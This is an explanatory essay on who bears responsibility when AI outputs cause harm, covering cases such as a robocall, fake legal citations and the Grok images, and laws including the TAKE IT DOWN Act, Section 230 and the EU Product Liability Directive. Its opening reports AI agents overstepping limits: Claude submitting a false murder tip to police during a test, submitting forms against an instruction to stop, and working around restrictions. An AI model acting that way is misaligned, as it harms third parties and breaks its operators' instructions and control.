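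Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This explanation fits the murder tip rather poorly, because Claude could complete its task without working around anything. Novaknown reports that the test's rules forbade logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not forms in general. Claude judged badly, since a false sighting in a murder case is plainly harmful, but the people who wrote the rules and pointed it at random live websites contributed at least as much to the outcome.

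In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Claude submitted the form anyway several times because it expected another confirmation page. Here the instruction was clear and the mistake was the model's. The recipient gets an unwanted form in both cases, and only the test records show that the fault lay in different places.

Those records belong to Anthropic. As Rijo points out, every finding in the report is self-reported, and the report does not give the number of incidents or of records reviewed. The police database shows that the tip arrived, but not why the model sent it. Anthropic's account is still more credible than a typical denial, because the company disclosed an incident that nobody else had noticed. The report describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal, but in Philadelphia that was because of a spam filter.

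A text watermark would almost certainly have failed here, because the tip was only about 40 tokens long. A web form also has no place for signed metadata. An agent identifier sent with the form would have worked much better, because the police could have rejected the tip automatically or contacted Anthropic the next morning.

### What settled the disputes

No watermark or signed record settled who or what was at fault in any of these cases. Four depended largely on someone's admission, and the other two on a company's account of its own systems. Most of the admissions came when it had become difficult to stay silent. Kramer spoke after the magician did, Copeland after an order to explain himself under oath, and Buscaglia after readers had found the invented books. The exception is the admission by the operator of the matplotlib agent, who has stayed anonymous.

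The robocall case is the only one in which investigators traced a hidden person through several companies without his help. This was possible because phone companies know their customers, keep call records and have to answer subpoenas, and because an industry group already existed to coordinate the search. No comparable system exists for tracing a paragraph that somebody copies from a chatbot into a translation tool and then into a post. In the doctor's case, an investigator could probably trace the article to the post, and the post to the account the agent used. Tracing the text further back would depend on whether the operator had kept the earlier version.

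The cases also suggest that finding the first error is often unnecessary. Wilner never learned which tool produced the fake citations, and the newspapers could have stopped the reading list without knowing that AI had written it. The source matters more for prevention, because a tool that produces one fake case will produce others for the next lawyer.

Cases that reach the news are not representative. Somebody noticed the harm, the victim was prominent or determined, and usually somebody confessed. If an unknown doctor loses a few patients because of a false claim and nobody works out why, no reporter will write about it. Confessions are therefore probably much rarer in ordinary cases than in these six. Watermarks might be more useful where nobody confesses, but the texts would often be too short or too heavily rewritten for a detector to find a watermark. The table shows how long after the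 harm the evidence that did most to explain it appeared, along with later rulings.

| Case and hops | Point in dispute | Evidence that settled it | Time taken | Would a watermark or signed record have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robocall:** consultant, voice-cloner, voice software, calling firm, carrier | Who ordered the calls, and whether it was a crime | Phone companies' records, emails and a confession. Forensic analysis identified the software. | 17 days to Kramer's name, 36 to his confession, almost 17 months to his acquittal | A little. A watermark could have led to the cloner's account. The signed caller ID was misleading. |
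| **Lacey v. State Farm:** AI tools, outline, second firm's draft, first firm's filing | Who should have checked, and whether a tool or a person made the first error | Sworn statements and the outline. The source of the first error is still unknown. | 4 days to the admission, 3 weeks to the sanctions | Hardly. The citations were too short, and a note in an email would have done more. |
| **Reading list:** AI tool, freelancer, syndicator, newspapers | Who should have checked | The freelancer's confession | 2 days | Possibly, if the tool marked its text and the syndicator had the detector |
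| **Grok:** employee or code update, system prompt, model, X | Whether the prompt, the code or the model was at fault | xAI's own statements, which outsiders could check only in part | 1 day in May, 4 days in July | A watermark, no. A signed log of prompts and changes, yes. |
| **Matplotlib:** operator, agent, several models, blog | Whether the agent or its operator chose to attack | Public activity records and the operator's anonymous account. Not fully settled. | About a week | A watermark, hardly. An agent identifier and signed logs, yes. |
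| **Philadelphia tip:** test designers, model, web form, spam filter | Whether the instructions or the model was at fault, and whether the warning came too late | Anthropic's test records, which the police database partly confirmed | 72 days to detection, 81 until the police knew | A watermark, no. An agent identifier, yes. |

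## Rules that assign responsibility without proof of origin

A victim does not always have to show that AI made the content, or which step in the pipeline went wrong. Some rules apply regardless of who or what made the content, so a court can apply them without an AI detector. Others stop a company from blaming its software, or make it disclose evidence that only it holds. Several of these rules could help the doctor or her patients, but most apply to whoever published the false story last and leave the model that generated it unchanged.

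### Intimate images and the 48-hour limit

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person it shows makes a valid request. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement of the person's good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. The person does not have to say whether the image is a photograph or a fake, and the platform does not have to find out.

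The Act's criminal offences do separate authentic intimate images from "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of an identifiable person, made or altered by technical means, that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. But the maximum penalty for publishing either is the same, two years in prison for an adult victim and three for a minor. The definition of a forgery covers any software, so a prosecutor need not show that the forger used AI rather than an ordinary photo editor.

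The takedown duty works less well after an image has taken several hops. A platform must make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", but a cropped version is not identical, so the victim may have to find and report each version on each platform. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, advises platforms to use hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The Act also exempts email and most sites whose operators choose the content themselves, so a newspaper's website would normally be exempt.

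Enforcement against platforms began on 19 May 2026. That month the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties, and the following week it warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexualised one. According to the FTC, these 12 companies appeared to have no process for removing images from their sites, and each violation could cost up to $53,088. A nudify company could add a removal request form and still let its tool make new images. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited further complaints in September. The letters and complaint forms don't show how many images platforms remove in time.

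Prosecutors have more results to show. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, was sentenced to 15 years in prison (Cole, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Publishing a digital forgery carries at most three years in prison, so most of his sentence probably rests on older laws.

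Critics worry that platforms will also remove lawful content. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate images published without consent do serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act does give platforms an incentive to remove images, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful one but are not liable for taking down a lawful one in good faith. It also gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting.

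This may be acceptable for intimate images, because wrongly removing a picture usually does less harm than leaving a sexual image online. It would be much harder to justify for the story about the doctor. If she could have an accusation removed within 48 hours by signing a statement that it was false, a doctor whom the board really had suspended could try the same, and the platform would have little time to check.

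### What defamation law can reach

Defamation law is the main remedy for a false accusation when nobody can prove where it originated. In the United States, a private person generally has to show that somebody published a false statement of fact about her, was at least careless about whether it was true, and harmed her reputation. Someone who repeats an accusation is generally as responsible for it as the person who first made it, so the journalist could not defend herself by pointing to the agent's post. The doctor would need the medical board's records and evidence that the journalist didn't check them.

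Fraud law also applies regardless of where a false statement originated, but it requires an intent to deceive. It would apply if someone used the false report of her suspension to trick her patients into handing over their insurance details. In the original story nobody intends to deceive anyone, so fraud law does not apply.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits whom the doctor can sue. Under it, providers and users of online services are not treated as the publishers of information that somebody else provided. Neither the platform that shows the article nor readers who merely share it are therefore liable. (In the EU, a platform can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and does not act promptly.) An American plaintiff can usually sue only whoever wrote the version that did the damage. A judgment against the journalist would bring compensation and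 probably a correction, but it would not change the first model or the agent's post.

### Suing the company behind the model

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over an accusation the model invented. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist found out that the accusation was false and published nothing. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

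The doctor's case would be stronger in some respects, because patients believed the story and some left her practice. Her patients also never saw the warnings that helped OpenAI, because those appear in the chat window and people don't copy them along with a paragraph. But the provider would argue that other people had carried the claim to those patients. She would also have to prove which model had produced it, whereas everyone in the Walters case knew which chatbot the journalist had used.

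Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over AI-generated search summaries that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result. The pipeline in this case was much shorter, because Google both ran the model and showed its output to the public. The case was still pending at the end of 2025, and by then no American court had held an AI company liable for defamation by its model.

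Whether Section 230 protects AI companies is also an open question. The law does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. A chatbot that invents a suspension seems to create new information, and the law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A company could reply that its model only recombines what users and websites supplied. The provider of the second model, which faithfully translated and shortened the accusation, would have a more plausible claim to immunity than the provider of the model that made it up.

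### Constitutional limits on output rules

The First Amendment limits American legislators who want a faster remedy than defamation law, because rules about the content of outputs usually regulate speech. In 2024 California passed AB 2839, which restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had used a synthetic voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws, finding that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230.

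Such laws put parody at risk, and American courts do not generally let the state ban a statement merely because it is false. Defamation and fraud law survive because they require more than falsehood, such as fault and harm to a particular person, but these requirements also make them slow. The Take It Down Act is legally safer because it covers only one type of image of an identifiable person, although courts may still have to decide whether its 48-hour rule causes too much lawful speech to be removed.

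Constitutional law can also make origin matter again. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects home possession of AI-generated child sexual abuse material that does not depict a real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. Under this ruling, a possession case can depend on whether the image shows a real child, so prosecutors again have to argue about where the image came from.

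### Companies that blame their software

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to its answer, a traveller could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the flight. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which did not allow applications after the flight, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

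In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". (The BBC later attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's description of the airline's argument.) He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

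Rivers decided this without learning how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave him no information about it. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, though it was best placed to prove it, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. If courts treated missing AI logs the same way, companies would have a strong reason to keep logs.

The decision is narrow because it depended on Air Canada's duty of care to Moffatt as a customer and on Moffatt's reliance on the answer. A patient who relied on the website that published misleading profiles of doctors might have a similar claim, and the website's operator could not defend itself by saying that its agents had written the profile. The doctor did not rely on the profile, so she would need defamation law, which is harder to use when every sentence is true.

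California has put a similar principle into a statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged in its bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that there were no examples of a defendant winning with this argument, so the law is mostly a precaution.

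Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows that evidence. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

Suppose the doctor finds the operator of the agent that posted the story and sues him in California. AB 316 bars the operator from arguing that the agent acted by itself. He can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a false post about a doctor, or that the first model's provider was more at fault.

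### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, counts as a product. The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

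Several companies can be liable for the same damage. If a chatbot is defective because of the model inside it, the victim can claim the full amount from either the chatbot's manufacturer or the model's. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market, which could include a developer that fine-tunes a model. According to the recitals, which explain the Directive's aims, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so an AI company in Europe will gain little by blaming its system's autonomy.

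The Directive also addresses the problem that the defendant usually holds the evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose its evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under certain conditions, the court must also presume that part of the claimant's case is true, although the defendant can rebut this presumption.

| What the court presumes | When |
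|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| The product was defective | It breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| The product was defective | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| The defect caused the damage | The claimant has established the defect, and the damage is typical of it |
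| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

Suppose a patient reads that the board has suspended his doctor, stops taking the medicine she prescribed and ends up in hospital. The Directive covers personal injury, and the patient can claim even though he never used the chatbot. The journalist's failure to check the story would not reduce the provider's liability. Warnings about errors would probably help the provider less than they helped OpenAI in Georgia, because under the Directive's recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

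The patient could still lose. The recitals also say that information is not a product, and they exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. Courts will have to decide whether the harm came from a false sentence, as the provider would argue, or from a defect in software that invents facts, as the patient would argue. He would also have to show whose system generated the sentence, because the presumptions cover defect and causation but not the manufacturer's identity. A provider that kept no record of its outputs may have nothing useful to disclose.

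Under the Directive, if nobody can identify a company in the EU that is liable for a product, the victim can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself. The rule extends to some online marketplaces, but not to people who pass on text. A similar rule for outputs would require each publisher to name its source or be liable for the claim, so the doctor could trace the claim back one source at a time. It would also conflict with journalists' right to protect their sources, so it would suit agents' operators better than newspapers.

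The doctor would recover less under the Directive than her injured patient. Income lost when patients leave is pure economic loss, which does not trigger liability by itself, and the Directive does not cover damage to reputation. She could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but for the rest she would have to rely on national defamation law, which the Directive leaves in place.

### The Grok images

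In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reports that Elon Musk at first joined in by having Grok put his own head on a bikini picture. As criticism grew, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences".

Musk blamed users in his warning, and police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X had reported them. Victims sued the developer, xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued a user. Regulators concentrated on the platform and the chatbot. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X. X restricted image editing to paying users and then announced technical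 measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

This should have been an easy case for output regulation. Grok posted many of the pictures from its own account in reply to users' public requests, so it was obvious that AI had made them and who had asked for them. One corporate group owned the model, the chatbot and the platform. But punishing users and removing pictures one by one could hardly keep up with a tool that made a new picture in seconds. The federal 48-hour rule was not yet in force, and it would not have solved this problem because it applies only after a victim has found the image, whereas changing the system could prevent more images from being made.

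Enforcement against outputs on this scale therefore tends to become regulation of systems. A company that is liable for thousands of unlawful images will need to stop producing them, even if the law sets no design requirements. Regulating systems is still different from regulating models, because xAI could refuse requests or check pictures before posting them without changing the model's weights. Howard's proposal to govern deployment would allow such requirements. The distinction is harder to maintain for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can remove the filters. Regulators would then have to pursue each person who runs the model, or require its developer to build limits into the weights, which others might undo by fine-tuning.

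Rules on systems also raise First Amendment problems. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick, who thinks people should shun such tools and does not admire Musk, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". A ban on a tool has to allow for everything people might lawfully make with it, whereas a court applying a rule on published images can consider one picture and whether the person in it consented.

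### Who ends up paying

The main objection to holding the last deployer responsible is that it may have to pay for faults it can't see or fix. A clinic that puts a chatbot on its website can't retrain the underlying model and usually can't inspect it. Experts with full logs often disagree about which step caused a failure, so a clinic without logs has little chance of finding out. Liability might only lead the clinic to buy insurance or drop the chatbot, leaving the model unchanged.

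Defenders of this approach reply that the clinic can pass the cost on by choosing a supplier that promises to cover such losses, which gives the supplier a reason to prevent them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that has compensated a victim can also seek reimbursement from others liable for the same damage, subject to national law. The legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and insurance before the new rules apply, so the Directive may already be changing how companies divide these costs.

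Recourse works better for large losses than for small ones. Suppose a company has paid a victim €20,000, thinks its supplier should bear 80% of that, and has an even chance of winning in court. Its expected recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 × €20,000 = €8,000. If the lawsuit would cost €10,000 whatever the result, the company is better off not suing. If it had paid €200,000 instead, the expected recovery would be €80,000 and suing would make sense. Small losses will therefore often stay with the last deployer unless a contract settles the shares in advance or several customers of the same supplier combine their claims.

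Contracts also depend on bargaining power, and a large model provider may refuse to promise a small clinic anything. The Directive prevents companies from excluding their liability to victims, but leaves them much more freedom to divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to recover compensation from a small software supplier. If a company builds defective non-commercial open-source software into its product, the company is liable to the victim, but the software's developer is not.

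Strangers in a pipeline have no contracts with each other. If the journalist pays the doctor, she will probably bear the whole cost, because she has no contract with the agent's operator and may not know who it is. This seems fair, since she could have prevented the harm with one call to the medical board. It would be much less fair to a clinic whose chatbot gives dangerous advice because of a fault that no customer could have found. The victim of such a fault needs a direct claim against the supplier. The Directive provides one by making the maker of a defective component liable alongside the company that built it into a product.
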